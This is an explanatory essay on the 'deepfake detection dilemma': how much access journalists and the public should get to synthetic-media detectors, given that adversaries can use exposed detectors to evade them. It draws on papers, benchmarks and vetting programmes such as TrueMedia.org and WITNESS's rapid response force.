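# The Deepfake Detection Dilemma: Who Should Have Access to Synthetic-Media Detectors

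## The 2021 paper: detectors, their users and their adversaries

Synthetic media are images, video, audio or text generated or altered with artificial intelligence. A deepfake is a realistic example that shows a person or an event falsely. Researchers and companies have built detectors, programs that estimate how likely a file is to be synthetic, and journalists, fact-checkers and human rights investigators want to use them. Adversaries, meaning anyone who tries to get synthetic media past a detector, can use them too, because if they can see what a detector catches, they can keep changing a fake until it gets through. Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) named this conflict in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* and argued that the more accessible detection becomes, the more easily adversaries circumvent it.

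TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit in Seattle, faced the dilemma in April 2024. It had built a free detector for journalists and fact-checkers ahead of that year's elections, and its founder, computer scientist Oren Etzioni, put the tool's accuracy at about 90%. Etzioni wanted to spread it as widely as possible, but GeekWire reported that the organisation still controlled who could use it, partly to keep adversaries from learning how to evade it. In September, with the US election approaching, TrueMedia.org opened the tool to everyone (*TrueMedia.org Makes Deepfake Detection Tool Freely Available to Public*, 2024). The service was expensive to run, and Etzioni told GeekWire that the cost contributed to the decision to close it. The departing team then put its detection models and source code online (*Open source release*, 2025), where anyone could reuse them, including makers of deepfakes who wanted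 to practise evading detection.

### What a detector looks for

Leibowicz and colleagues use "detector" to mean a tool that looks for artifacts, the traces that generating software leaves in a file. Some artifacts are inconsistent with the physical world, such as teeth that disappear or a hat that is partly liquid. Others are statistical abnormalities that people would not notice, such as an unnatural pattern in the frequencies of a voice recording. Most detectors are neural networks, programs that learn from examples. Developers show the network many real and synthetic files, and it adjusts its internal numbers until it can tell them apart. It then gives each new file a score, usually a probability.

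Burt and Horvitz (2020) described a detector of this kind, Microsoft's Video Authenticator, in *New steps to combat disinformation*. It searched each frame for the boundary where software had blended a new face into the picture, and for faint fading or grey tones that the eye can miss. It showed a percentage for every frame as the video played. Microsoft offered it only to organisations such as newsrooms and political campaigns, through an intermediary. Burt and Horvitz thought deepfakes would inevitably beat conventional detection, and recommended the tool for the short run.

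Detection methods can become outdated very quickly. In 2018 the computer scientist Siwei Lyu noticed that people in deepfake videos hardly blinked. Few people keep photographs of themselves with their eyes shut, so the software's training data included few examples of closed eyes. Lyu's team put a draft paper about this online. A few weeks later, as WIRED reported in *These New Tricks Can Outsmart Deepfake Videos*, the team received anonymous emails with links to deepfakes whose subjects blinked more normally. Makers could fix the flaw just by adding pictures of closed eyes to the training data. In 2019 Lyu confirmed in The Conversation that the makers of the latest deepfakes had adapted.

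An artifact detector needs nothing except the file, which is why a platform can run one on every upload. The weakness has the same origin, since the adversary controls everything in the file. Leibowicz and colleagues list three other kinds of evidence, and all of them come from outside it:

- **Identifiable source material.** An investigator finds the original that someone altered, for instance a speech from six months earlier.
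- **External context.** The candidate was abroad on the day in question, or has a bad shoulder and cannot lift an arm the way the figure on screen does, or the sun is in the wrong place for the hour.
- **Non-corroborating media.** Other footage of the same event, perhaps from a second camera, does not match.

A forger can't defeat evidence from outside the image by cleaning up the pixels. When a fake photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on X, the local fire department debunked it, and two large accounts then deleted their posts. Columbia Journalism Review's *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025) reports that the stock market had already dipped by then. Finding outside evidence takes people and time, and often an archive to search.

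Journalists therefore treat a detector's score as one piece of evidence among several. Emmanuelle Saliba, who left ABC for the detection company GetReal, described its product to Columbia Journalism Review as one "layer of confirmation". This caution is reasonable because performance varies widely with the kind of file. In an experiment covered in Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos*, one algorithm judged still images of faces correctly about 97% of the time and another averaged 79%. On 70 short videos, the algorithms did about as well as chance, while some 1,900 human viewers averaged 63%.

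### Whom the authors consulted

The paper grew out of work at the Partnership on AI, Leibowicz's employer at the time. This nonprofit brings technology companies together with media and civil society groups, and in May 2020 it held a series of workshops for around 40 representatives of journalism, fact-checking, human rights, technology, media forensics and disinformation research. *Manipulated Media Detection Requires More Than Tools*, its account of the workshops, already describes most of the dilemma. Adversaries will eventually beat any detection tool that is public. One expert suggested that someone with unlimited access to a detector would need only a day to create a generator that fools it. Yet participants also wanted the large platforms to share their tools with front-line journalists and civic groups around the world. The platforms avoided doing so widely because they feared such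 attacks.

For the paper, Leibowicz and colleagues consulted ten people in three one-hour sessions and gave them three weeks to review the first ideas. Three worked in research and development at global media organisations, two were machine learning researchers, one managed products at a large technology company, and two worked on AI and content policy at such companies. The other two were experts in human rights and the global threats of synthetic media. On their conference poster, they also credit Partnership on AI's steering committee on media integrity. According to the Partnership's *On AI & Media Integrity*, the committee's members included technology companies such as Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft, news organisations such as the BBC and the *New York Times*, and civil society groups such as First Draft and WITNESS. The committee had earlier advised on the Deepfake Detection Challenge,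 a Facebook-funded competition to produce better detectors.

Consultation is a good way to learn what practitioners need and fear. Fact-checkers, for example, badly wanted a reverse search for video to help them find source material, and many journalists regarded detection as a specialist's job. But consultation cannot measure how often adversaries actually evade detectors, or how much more often they do so once a detector becomes public. The one-day figure is one expert's estimate. The workshops also did not settle whom a detector should be able to withstand. Partnership on AI reported no consensus on the actual threats, including which manipulations malicious actors were likely to try. Most malicious manipulated media at the time came from much simpler techniques than AI, such as ordinary editing and false captions.

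### Who uses detectors, and how much each use gives away

Leibowicz and colleagues sort the uses of detectors into "detection contexts" and order them by exposure, meaning how much outsiders can learn about the detector. They mention seven contexts, but their table lists six.

| Context | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Nation-shaking media, which could alter the lives of millions | Top forensics experts | Examine one item in extreme detail, perhaps with customised tools |
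| Suspect media in investigations of disinformation, abuse or crime | Journalists, open-source investigators, police | Examine items closely by eye, mostly with standard tools |
| Investigations with automated help | Disinformation researchers, platforms' threat analysts | Run many files through a detector, then review the results |
| Content that users have flagged | Platforms and their users | Check the flagged items automatically |
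| Whole platforms | Platforms | Check all content automatically |
| Tools for the general public | Everyday people, non-specialist journalists, civil society groups | Submit a file or an account and read a verdict written for non-experts |

At the top of the table, a handful of experts apply a restricted tool to a few files, so an adversary learns little, perhaps a single verdict on a single video. A platform may apply its detector billions of times, and a user whose upload gets a warning label learns something about what the detector catches. An adversary can test a fake against a public tool before releasing it.

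The order is rough, though. A platform that scans everything and uses the results only for internal statistics is near the bottom of the table, yet according to the paper it gives adversaries no signal. How often a detector runs matters less than whether the people whose media it checks learn the results.

Detection tools have also moved from specialists to the public. Reporters, police and ordinary social media users who needed a file checked often had to "go through someone like me", Lyu, a detection specialist, said in University at Buffalo's *UB’s DeepFake-o-Meter democratizes deepfake detection* (2024). Lyu's laboratory built the DeepFake-o-Meter, an open-source platform that combines several detection algorithms, so that people could check files themselves.

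Besides evasion, public access carries the risk that untrained people will trust a wrong result. In a video from March 2021, a detained politician in Myanmar described giving cash and gold to Aung San Suu Kyi, the leader whom the military had just overthrown. The face and voice seemed distorted, so amateur investigators ran the video through an online detector, which put the likelihood of a fake at over 90%. WITNESS (2021), a human rights organisation that specialises in video, judged that it was probably not a deepfake. The amateurs did not know how such tools work or when they fail, and they had no expert to consult. If WITNESS is right, the result was a false positive, in which a detector flags real media as synthetic. Leibowicz and colleagues concentrate on false negatives, in which synthetic media pass as real. Adversaries usually want false negatives, but concentrating on them leaves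 out much of what goes wrong when untrained people use a detector.

### Two scales of skill and six invented people

The authors rank adversaries on two scales. One measures technical competence in making synthetic media. "Novel resource actors" can do original research and build complex systems from scratch. "Common resource actors" rely on those systems but can assemble their own tools from them. "Consumer resource actors" use apps and websites, and can make content but not tools. The paper's example is DeepNude, software that turned photographs of clothed people into fake nudes without their consent. Its creators belong in the first group. The authors put its users in the second, because the software removed most of the work and expertise such fakes had required, though the most realistic results still took some understanding of the system.

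The 2021 paper predicted that making deepfakes would take less skill as research turned into consumer products, and it now does. Lyu (2026), in *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025*, writes that consumer tools have pushed the technical barrier "almost to zero". Anyone can describe an idea, have a language model draft the script and get polished video in minutes.

The other scale measures skill at avoiding detection. A "novel anti-detection actor" invents methods of circumvention. A "determined" one can probe a detector and combine methods that others invented, and a "consumer" one can only use a ready-made evasion tool. It makes sense to keep the scales separate, since someone may be able to make a convincing video on a phone without knowing how to get it past a platform's filter. Lyu's observation is mostly about making media. But the newest video models also produce faces without the flicker and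 the warping around eyes and jawline that once gave deepfakes away, so the user of a consumer app now avoids some of the old artifacts without trying.

To give engineers and non-engineers something common to talk about, the authors invented six personas:

- **Nation-state Nancy** runs technology for a secret military intelligence organisation and has first-rate researchers on the payroll.
- **Market-manipulator Mike** has similar skill and works for a crooked hedge fund. Mike may need to fool trading algorithms for only a fraction of a second.
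- **Researcher Roberta** heads a laboratory that publishes ways of defeating detectors, in the belief that open attacks lead to stronger systems.
- **Open Ophelia** is a student who builds Roberta's code into free video-editing software, to make better digital art.
- **Propagandist Paul** makes political content for profit with consumer apps and shares it in 30 online groups.
- **Bully Bob** is a teenager who fakes videos of schoolmates.

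Nancy and Mike can do their own research. The others matter because of what passes between them.

### From Roberta's laboratory to Bob's phone

Leibowicz and colleagues illustrate the dilemma with a story on their poster. Roberta creates a detector and posts it online, and a social network starts using it. Bob makes a deepfake of a classmate, and the network detects it. Nancy retrains a generator against the published detector until its output evades it almost every time. Meanwhile, Ophelia uses Roberta's detector to improve the art software. Bob makes his next deepfake with that software, and the network misses it.

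A detector can be used to improve a generator. One of the main ways to train a generator is to set it against a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to tell synthetic files from real ones. Training adjusts the generator until the discriminator can no longer tell them apart. A published detector can serve as the discriminator, and a generator trained against it learns to leave out the traces the detector relies on. Ophelia has a reason to do this even if she doesn't care about detectors, because she wants realistic pictures and fewer artifacts make them more realistic.

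In the paper's scenario, Roberta trains a generator against every publicly available detector and publishes the result. Ophelia adds it to a video editor, which lets Paul and Bob defeat those detectors with a few clicks, though neither could have written the code. Leibowicz and colleagues concede that Paul and Bob often will not use it because they already use other software. Much of the time, Paul does just as well by resharing fakes that other people made. The personas show how evasion could spread, and the blinking episode shows that makers respond to published research, but neither shows how many people like Paul and Bob there are.

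Withholding a detector may not stop Nancy, who can steal or rebuild one that researchers keep to themselves. "The Deepfake Detection Dilemma" argues that it would, however, cut off what unskilled adversaries get through Ophelia. The paper calls her a novel resource actor at this point, although by its own definitions a student who adapts Roberta's code belongs in the middle group. The case for restricting access therefore rests mainly on the threat from unskilled adversaries. Anyone who thinks these adversaries are few, or that they will stay with cruder fakes, has less reason to accept the harm to research and openness.

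Roberta would object that secrecy only hides flaws. Many in computer security agree, and consider "security through obscurity" harmful. Leibowicz and colleagues respond that efforts against fraud have often depended on a period of obscurity. They also acknowledge that publishing attacks may have an ambiguous net effect in related fields.

### What the paper concludes

The authors conclude that there is no "best" approach. They favour something between full secrecy and full openness, and they want makers of generators to mark their output so that detection depends less on artifacts. They doubt that governments could impose rules on how far developers expose their detectors, given how earlier attempts to restrict strong cryptography turned out. They leave to later work the questions of who should get access, what kind of access they should get, and who should decide. Leibowicz and Ovadya returned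 to these questions within months, with two co-authors, in *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology* (Stray, Ovadya and colleagues, 2021).

They also limited how long their analysis would apply. They wrote that the contest between generators and detectors ends once synthetic media carry no artifacts that distinguish them from real recordings. Lyu judges that ordinary viewers, and in some cases institutions, can no longer tell the two apart. That is a weaker condition than the absence of artifacts, because software can detect traces that people cannot see, and Lyu still counts forensic tools among the worthwhile defences.

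## How exposure weakens a detector

Whoever builds a detector decides how much outsiders can learn about it. Leibowicz and colleagues sort the choices into five levels of exposure, from a detector that anyone can download to one that nobody outside the organisation knows about.

### Five levels of exposure

A detector is most exposed when its developer publishes the trained model, which includes the neural network's design and its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone can then run it on their own computer as often as they like, and nobody sees what they try. Leibowicz and colleagues conclude that any adversary skilled enough to probe a detector can hide the traces a public model looks for, and that the most skilled can use the model to make generators more realistic. Stray and colleagues point out that if the developer also releases the training data, an adversary can see which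 kinds of fake are missing from it and guess what the detector will overlook. The developer can release a better model later but cannot recall the old one.

With open queries, the developer keeps the model on a server, and anyone can submit a file and read the verdict. Each submission is a query. The adversary never sees the weights but can submit altered versions of a fake until one passes. Anyone can make a few attempts by hand, but a thousand take some programming. A social network that automatically labels synthetic uploads belongs at this level even if it has never offered a detector, because users learn the verdict by posting, and an adversary can hide among millions of them. The operator still has the model and a record of who submitted what, and can suspend an account or replace the detector overnight.

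A public untrained model is a detector that researchers have described in full without releasing the weights. An adversary needs engineers, computing power and a large collection of real and synthetic files to use the description, so only organisations such as intelligence services can do it. In the paper's example, Facebook and a hostile state each train a version of a published design. The two versions fail on slightly different fakes, so Facebook's still catches some that got past the state's, but far fewer than if the state had had no detector to practise against. The defender's advantage comes from its weights and training data, and it shrinks as the adversary's own data improve.

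Under controlled access, only approved users can query the detector, perhaps a fixed number of times, so an adversary has to get hold of an approved account. Leibowicz and colleagues think only the state adversary among their six personas could do this. They imagine it stealing a *New York Times* reporter's password and testing a planned disinformation campaign against Google's detectors, until Google notices the jump in traffic and locks the account. By then the adversary may know whether the detectors catch its campaign, but it doesn't have the model, and Google can shut it out. A developer who gives partners a copy to run themselves can't shut an adversary out this way, and can't know whether someone has compromised a partner.

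The last level is private use. One organisation runs the detector, tells nobody that it exists and never lets outsiders infer its verdicts. Adversaries learn nothing about it, so the organisation keeps every technical advantage. But it can do very little with the results, because once it labels or removes posts, people can work out what the detector catches.

### What acting on a verdict gives away

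Leibowicz and colleagues rank the possible responses by how much they reveal to an adversary. Immediate action by a platform reveals the most, because if a warning label appears moments after an upload, the adversary knows which file triggered it and can try another.

A strong signal also identifies the file, but it comes later or from another source. The platform may wait before it acts, a newsroom may publicly call the file fake, or the police may use it as evidence against its maker. The signal is weak if a platform acts on an account or group after a delay and does not reveal which post was the cause. Aggregate statistics give no signal. Explaining a verdict, for example by naming the tool or the type of manipulation it found, tells adversaries more, but leaving out the explanation may make the public less willing to believe the verdict.

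A platform that delays its response to protect its detector also leaves victims unprotected in the meantime. The paper's teenage bully, for example, only needs a fake of a classmate to stay up for a few hours. Nobody has measured how much adversaries learn from each kind of response, so we can't use the scale to decide how long a platform should wait. Leibowicz and colleagues still conclude from it that every use of a detector makes it less likely to work in future, especially against adversaries who can do their own research.

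### A thousand tries

According to "The Deepfake Detection Dilemma", an adversary who can query a detector freely can defeat one that is 99.9% accurate by testing, on average, 1,000 variations of the same fake. Suppose the detector catches each variation with probability *p*, independently of the others. It catches all of the first *n* with probability *p*ⁿ, so the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − *p*ⁿ. The mean number of tries needed to get one through is 1/(1 − *p*), which is 1,000 when *p* is 0.999.

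| Chance of catching each try | Mean number of tries | Chance of a pass within 10 tries | Within 100 | Within 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 100 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A limit of ten queries per account protects a 99.9% detector only where accounts are hard to obtain. An adversary with 100 accounts has 1,000 tries again, and the chance of success goes back up to 63%. Stray and colleagues note that the operator of a secured service can also watch for a suspicious volume or pattern of queries. A thousand near-copies from one account would stand out, but the operator might miss ten from each of 100 accounts unless it compares files across accounts.

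Limiting the number of tries also helps a good detector much more than a mediocre one. If a detector catches 99.9% of fakes, its operator can allow about 50 tries in total and still keep an adversary's chance of success below 5%. If it catches only 90%, the adversary has a 10% chance on the first try.

The assumption that each try is independent is doubtful, however, because variations of one fake share most of their traces. If the detector relies on a trace that survives in all of them, the thousandth try is no more likely to succeed than the first. In the extreme case, a detector could catch every version of 999 fakes and miss every version of one other. It would still catch 99.9% on average, but an adversary would gain nothing by altering and resubmitting a fake it had caught.

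Real detectors are uneven in this way. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine published detectors on short videos of people speaking, made with seven recent generators. It measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real video. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. One detector reached 93% on videos that Alibaba's Wan 2.2 had made from text, but 57% on those from Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5.

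Many detectors return a score. An adversary who sees the score fall after a change knows that the change helped, and may need far fewer than 1,000 tries. That figure illustrates why repeated queries are dangerous, and could be too high or too low for any actual detector. *RAID* (2025) reports experiments confirming that deliberate evasion is a serious weakness of current detectors, and that success against some often carries over to others.

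It also assumes a detector that catches 99.9% of fakes, and tests on circulating media have found nothing close to that. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested commercial tools on political images and videos from social media. Several companies advertised accuracy above 98 or 99%, but four of the tools scored below 65% on the images.

### What secrecy cannot fix

The Deepfake Detection Challenge showed that detectors can do badly on unfamiliar videos even when nobody has tried to evade them. Its 2,114 participants submitted models between December 2019 and March 2020, after training them on videos Facebook had made with paid actors. Facebook then ran the models on 10,000 videos the participants had never seen. Half were deepfakes, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. The model that led on Facebook's own data, with about 83% accuracy, fell to about 57% and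 905th place. The eventual winner fell from about 82% to 65%. According to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), no participant reached 70%.

Half of the second set came from the internet and half was new footage of actors, as Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) explain in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, so Leibowicz and colleagues are only partly right to call it "user data". The best AUC on the internet videos alone was 73%. The models failed because these fakes differed from the ones they had learned from, not because the people who made them were trying to evade the contestants' models. Keeping a model private does not prevent this kind of failure. Erokhin and Komendantova (2026), in *A Review of Tools and Technologies to Combat Deepfakes*, found that similar substantial drops recur across surveys and benchmarks.

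#### Rare fakes and false alarms

Secrecy doesn't help with false positives either, and these can far outnumber correct detections when fakes are rare. Dolhansky and colleagues thought deepfakes might make up less than one in a million videos on a real platform. If the rate were exactly one in a million, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of real videos would flag about 1,000 real videos in every million and, at best, the one fake. The odds would still be about a thousand to one that a flagged video is real.

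Test sets hide this problem because they contain so many fakes. Dolhansky and colleagues correct for it with weighted precision, TP/(TP + αFP), where TP is the number of fakes the detector catches and FP is the number of real videos it flags. The weight α is the ratio of real videos to fakes in actual traffic, divided by the same ratio in the test set. Suppose a detector catches 90 of 100 fakes and flags 5 of 100 real videos. Without the weight, 95% of its warnings are right, but with an α of 100, only 15% are.

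The estimate of one in a million dates from 2020, and synthetic video has become much more common since. If one upload in 100 is synthetic, a false positive rate of 0.1% produces about 990 false alarms per million uploads, compared with up to 10,000 correct warnings. False alarms make up an even smaller share of warnings for journalists, who mostly check files that somebody already suspects. A detector can therefore be useful in a newsroom even if it produces too many false alarms on a platform that scans every upload.

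An operator can raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but then more fakes get through. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, report this trade-off for a detector from their own company, BitMind. When they set it to flag 1% of real files, it caught 58% of the fake images in a collection from 2024 and only 24% of the fake videos. At one fake per million files, that setting would produce about 42,000 false alarms for every fake video it caught.

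Accuracy figures can hide all of this. In the test set of *VendorBench-100* (2026), 79 of the 100 images are fake, so a program that calls everything fake is 79% accurate. Lin and colleagues tested three commercial tools on video, and none beat a program that always answered "fake".

#### Why open detectors do worse

Miyachi and Uys used *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, which offers the clearest comparison of open and commercial detectors on media that actually circulated. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) assembled the collection from files that social media users and users of TrueMedia.org's detector had flagged as suspicious during 2024. It includes 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images. The best open models, used as their developers had published them, had an AUC of 63% on video and 56% on images, while the best commercial models reached 79% and 90%. The highest accuracy among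 commercial models was 78% on video, 82% on images and 89% on audio, though the audio figure is probably too high because the labelling team had used commercial detectors to help decide which recordings were fake.

The best commercial model for images caught 71% of the fakes. If tries were independent, an adversary would need between three and four on average to get a fake past it, and would still have an 82% chance of success with a limit of five queries.

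The gap between open and commercial models is not a reliable measure of how much exposure weakens a detector. Adversaries can study the open models, which perform worse, but the two groups also differ in other ways. Companies keep updating their detectors and can pay for fresh training data, while many academic models have not changed since publication. Many commercial detectors are also partly exposed, since almost anyone can buy queries. None of these benchmarks isolates the effect of exposure. To do that, researchers would have to publish one detector, withhold an equally good one, and compare how often new fakes evade each.

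The evidence is limited, but Chandra and colleagues suggest that the companies' advantage may come mainly from their training data. When they retrained the open models on part of their collection, the best one for video reached 75% accuracy, close to the commercial figure of 78%, and its AUC was slightly higher. For images, *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that a simple open approach achieves 81%, one point below the best commercial model.

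Newer fakes give a similar result. All nine detectors in Shykula and colleagues' main test were trained on a dataset published in 2019, and the best had an AUC of only 70% on the recent videos. After the team retrained that detector on videos from a single open generator, HunyuanVideo, its AUC rose to at least 93% on three of the four commercial generators, none of which were in its training data. On the fourth it stayed at about 70%, and retraining on a different generator slightly lowered the detector's average AUC. New data can restore much of the lost performance, but developers can't be sure in advance which data will work.

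Exposure can still weaken a detector, because adversaries can practise against it. But old training data can weaken it too, so a developer who hides a detector and then stops updating it will probably end up with a poor one.

### The dispute over secrecy

Computer security researchers who distrust secrecy expect adversaries to find out eventually how a system works, and want it to stay secure when they do. Developers learn what to repair from published attacks. Cryptographers can publish their designs because only the key must stay secret, and users can change a key if it leaks. A detector's weights are like a key in that a developer can keep them secret while publishing the design. But adversaries learn a little about the weights from every verdict they see, and changing the weights requires retraining the detector.

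Some experience supports the case for open attacks. Before the winning models from the Deepfake Detection Challenge were made public, Meta worked with teams at three universities who tried to trick the models to find their weaknesses. *RAID*, which supplies images made to fool detectors, argues in its ethics statement that publication mainly benefits defenders, because it lets developers test against methods that adversaries already had.

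BitMind runs a continuous competition in which some participants earn rewards for supplying synthetic media and others for detectors that catch it. The company builds its product from the winning detectors. Miyachi and Uys found that this product matched the best commercial detector on images in Deepfake-Eval-2024 and did slightly better on video. However, they compared their April 2026 version with competitors' versions from December 2024, so theirs had 16 more months of development. BitMind keeps the finished detector's weights private, so its results support letting many people attack a detector during development, but not publishing the detector that people rely on.

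In reply, Leibowicz and colleagues point to fraud prevention. A bank that introduces a new check on payments benefits until fraudsters work out what the check is, even if they are bound to do so eventually. The paper gives no example or figures, but the deepfakes that began to blink within weeks of Lyu's draft fit the pattern. They add that researchers may publish an attack when nobody knows how to fix the flaw, which helps adversaries but not defenders. They accept that if developers share too little, fewer people will work on detection and most defenders will miss the latest advances.

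Much of the disagreement is about whether defenders can repair a detector before adversaries exploit the published attack. A company that retrains its detector every few months has a fair chance, but a newsroom still running a free model it downloaded two years ago has almost none, because nobody will retrain it.

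## How restricted access would work, and whom it leaves out

Giving journalists a detector while keeping it from adversaries requires a way to tell them apart. Leibowicz and colleagues end their paper by asking who gets access, what sort of access they get, and how to choose them. A national newspaper's verification desk is an easy case, but it is harder to decide about a freelance reporter or an activist whose government calls them a criminal. A rule strict enough to stop a careful impostor will probably shut out some of these people too.

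*The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* advises developers to aim for "goldilocks exposure", sharing neither too much nor too little. Sharing too much lets adversaries practise evading detection, and sharing too little holds back defenders. Researchers already share some datasets privately, and the paper suggests sharing trained models in a similar way, perhaps with closer monitoring. The advice doesn't specify the right amount, but the paper sketches a system that could deliver it.

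### One video, several detectors

Suppose a reporter at a small radio station receives a video that seems to show a candidate buying votes, two days before a local election. Under the paper's scheme, the reporter would have an account with a detector that runs on its developer's servers. The account would come from a vetting organisation, a trusted body that decides who in its network may use the detector (the paper's example is First Draft). The developer would limit the number of queries and monitor them. It would also offer only a weaker version of its best detector, so that an intruder would learn less about the best one.

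If the video could do serious harm, it would then be escalated to people with better detectors, and perhaps to the few trusted organisations that hold the most powerful models. The paper bases escalation on potential harm rather than on the first detector's score, which is sensible because a weak detector will pass some fakes as real. But someone has to judge the harm, and a video that could start a riot in one district may look trivial to an analyst abroad.

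Stolen accounts are a weak point. A hostile state that can steal a password from the *New York Times*, as in the paper's scenario, can also steal one from a radio station. Query limits and the weaker detector would contain the damage. A leak from one of the trusted organisations would be worse, because they would hold copies of the strongest models and the developer could not take a leaked copy back.

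Vetting organisations might also turn away people who need help. Leibowicz and colleagues want them to share access as widely as possible but risk losing it if they vet carelessly. The paper proposes no particular reward for sharing widely. An organisation could lose access for its whole network by admitting one impostor but would lose nothing by refusing ten honest strangers, so a cautious one will favour people it already knows.

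Restricted access also needs funding for vetting, training and the accounts of newsrooms that cannot afford them. "The Deepfake Detection Dilemma" also proposes forensics service providers, which would examine files for these newsrooms and would probably need outside funding. It warns that without enough investment, restrictions might protect detection in wealthier countries and leave people in poorer ones with little access. It acknowledges the possible reply that this would still be better than useless detectors everywhere, which unrestricted access could plausibly produce, but it favors aiming for equity anyway. The reply is stronger if people without a detector can get an answer from someone who has one.

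### Releasing later, or checking on request

Partnership on AI had proposed a simpler compromise in March 2020, in its report on the Deepfake Detection Challenge. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020), researchers would publish their papers at once and share the code privately with selected parties. Everyone else would get the code 6 to 12 months later, giving defenders a head start.

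Delaying the release of a detector's code does not stop forgers from using an idea that has already been published. Forgers needed only Lyu's draft paper to make deepfakes that blink, and it took them weeks. Delay works better when a detector's strength lies in its weights and training data, because a paper can leave those out. Even then, the last people given access get the detector up to a year late, when it may be out of date.

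In September 2021, after a workshop with about 50 organisations, Stray and colleagues set out six levels of access, which describe what a user receives. The exposure levels in the earlier paper instead describe what outsiders can learn about a detector.

| Level of access | What the user receives | What an intruder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Source code, training data and a working program | Work out the method and find its blind spots |
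| Software to run | A program on the user's own computer | Take it apart and test fakes without limit |
| Open service | A site where anyone can upload files | Test many variations, unless the operator sets a limit |
| Secured service | An account, after vetting | Test some variations before the operator suspends the account |
| Detection on demand | An answer from an allied group that has access | Submit files to people who may ask where they came from |
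| Developer only | Nothing | Nothing, without breaking into the developer's systems |

Stray and colleagues describe the risks of the first four levels, and the last two entries follow from how those arrangements work.

Detection on demand is the most useful addition. The radio reporter could benefit from a detector too sensitive to hand out, without needing an account or forensic training. An analyst would interpret the score. An adversary could pose as a reporter and learn a verdict or two, but an analyst would surely notice if they submitted a thousand versions of the same video. However, every request takes up an expert's time.

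### Controlled and open

Stray and colleagues use "detection equity" to mean the fair provision of both detection tools and the capacity to use them. Technology companies hold most of the power because they mostly build the detectors, while civil society groups mostly use them. Power is also unequal between richer and poorer countries.

At meetings in 2019 and 2020, people in some of the countries concerned had already told WITNESS what they needed. According to WITNESS (2020), Brazilian participants asked for cheap tools that could explain their results. Participants in sub-Saharan Africa feared that advanced techniques would take a long time to reach grassroots and indigenous groups, or even news outlets. Some proposals were modest, such as regional centres that several organisations could share, or a database of experts whom journalists could call.

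In early 2021 WITNESS and Partnership on AI asked some of the same people about the detection dilemma in focus groups of 12 to 15. The organisers started from the idea of controlled access through an intermediary, and many participants leaned towards it. Participants also wanted open tools, especially for the most vulnerable and worst-funded groups, so WITNESS concluded that access had to be "controlled AND open". Some worried that commercial products would dominate, and many cared about free software on principle.

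Participants also doubted that outsiders would choose the right intermediaries. A foreign developer might assume that people trust a country's biggest media company, or might not know about its government ties. The groups suggested bodies such as the International Fact-Checking Network and Abraji, Brazil's association of investigative journalists. But local activists may never approach a vetting organisation that a developer in California finds satisfactory.

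A system can include both an open detector and a stronger controlled one, but people may trust the open one too much, as the amateurs in Myanmar did when an open detector flagged the detained politician's video. WITNESS concluded from that case that open tools without support or explanation are "more dangerous than useful".

That judgement is a little broader than the case supports. Restricting the detector would have prevented the false alarm, but people in Myanmar would still have had a suspicious video and nobody to send it to. An expert could have told them that distorted sound and pictures can mislead a detector, and that even real footage doesn't show whether a prisoner is speaking freely.

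### Vetting in practice

Several services now restrict access, and each chooses its users differently. Northwestern University's Global Online Deepfake Detection System is free for journalists who register with a work email address. When it opened, it accepted only a limited number, from news organisations it had verified (Northwestern University's *Deepfake-Detection System Is Now Live* (2024)). Vetting people this way takes little effort, but it leaves out freelancers without a newsroom address and the community leaders whom the focus groups wanted to include. It would also admit anyone who had taken over a reporter's mailbox.

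TrueMedia.org has repeatedly changed who can use its platform. It first admitted only approved users, opened to the public in September 2024 and then closed. Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy later took it over, as the school announced in *TrueMedia finds new home at Georgetown’s McCourt School*. In 2026, TrueMedia says that "the technology is open" and its methods can be inspected, but visitors must request access to the platform, which is relaunching as a closed beta with a waiting list.

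The two positions are compatible, because a developer can publish code and still restrict the service that runs it. TrueMedia.org had already done something similar with its open-source release. According to the instructions in *ml-models*, a copy of its code repository, researchers who wanted the trained weights had to email the team their affiliation, purpose and a project outline, and only verified users received the weights. The release was therefore less open than it sounded, because the code without the weights is close to what Leibowicz and colleagues call a public untrained model.

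The Georgetown service also has people check every result its models produce. This should catch some errors like those that misled people in Myanmar, but it limits how many files the service can handle.

Commercial vendors can also choose their customers. In *Deepfake Detection Is for Everyone*, Ben Colman, chief executive of the detection company Reality Defender, wrote that the company had decided early on not to offer its product to consumers. The reason he gave was fairness, not the risk of helping people evade detection. He argued that ordinary people shouldn't have to check every post, and that if only some of them had a detector, the rest would be worse off. The company would therefore sell to platforms, banks, governments and news organisations, which could protect everyone who uses them. The statement was still on its website in the summer of 2026.

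Restricted access could protect many people who have never heard of a detector. It does little for someone who distrusts the institution in the middle, such as an activist who wants to check a video the government released. A small newsroom that can't afford the product gains nothing from it.

### The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force

The closest thing to the escalation described in the 2021 paper is WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, launched in March 2023. It connects journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups with specialists who examine suspicious files for them. During the pilot year, about 40 experts from research and industry analysed dozens of clips, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). WITNESS selected six high-impact cases for deeper investigation. It took on some of the hardest cases and told would-be members that expansion would depend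 on resources (WITNESS's *Expression of interest*).

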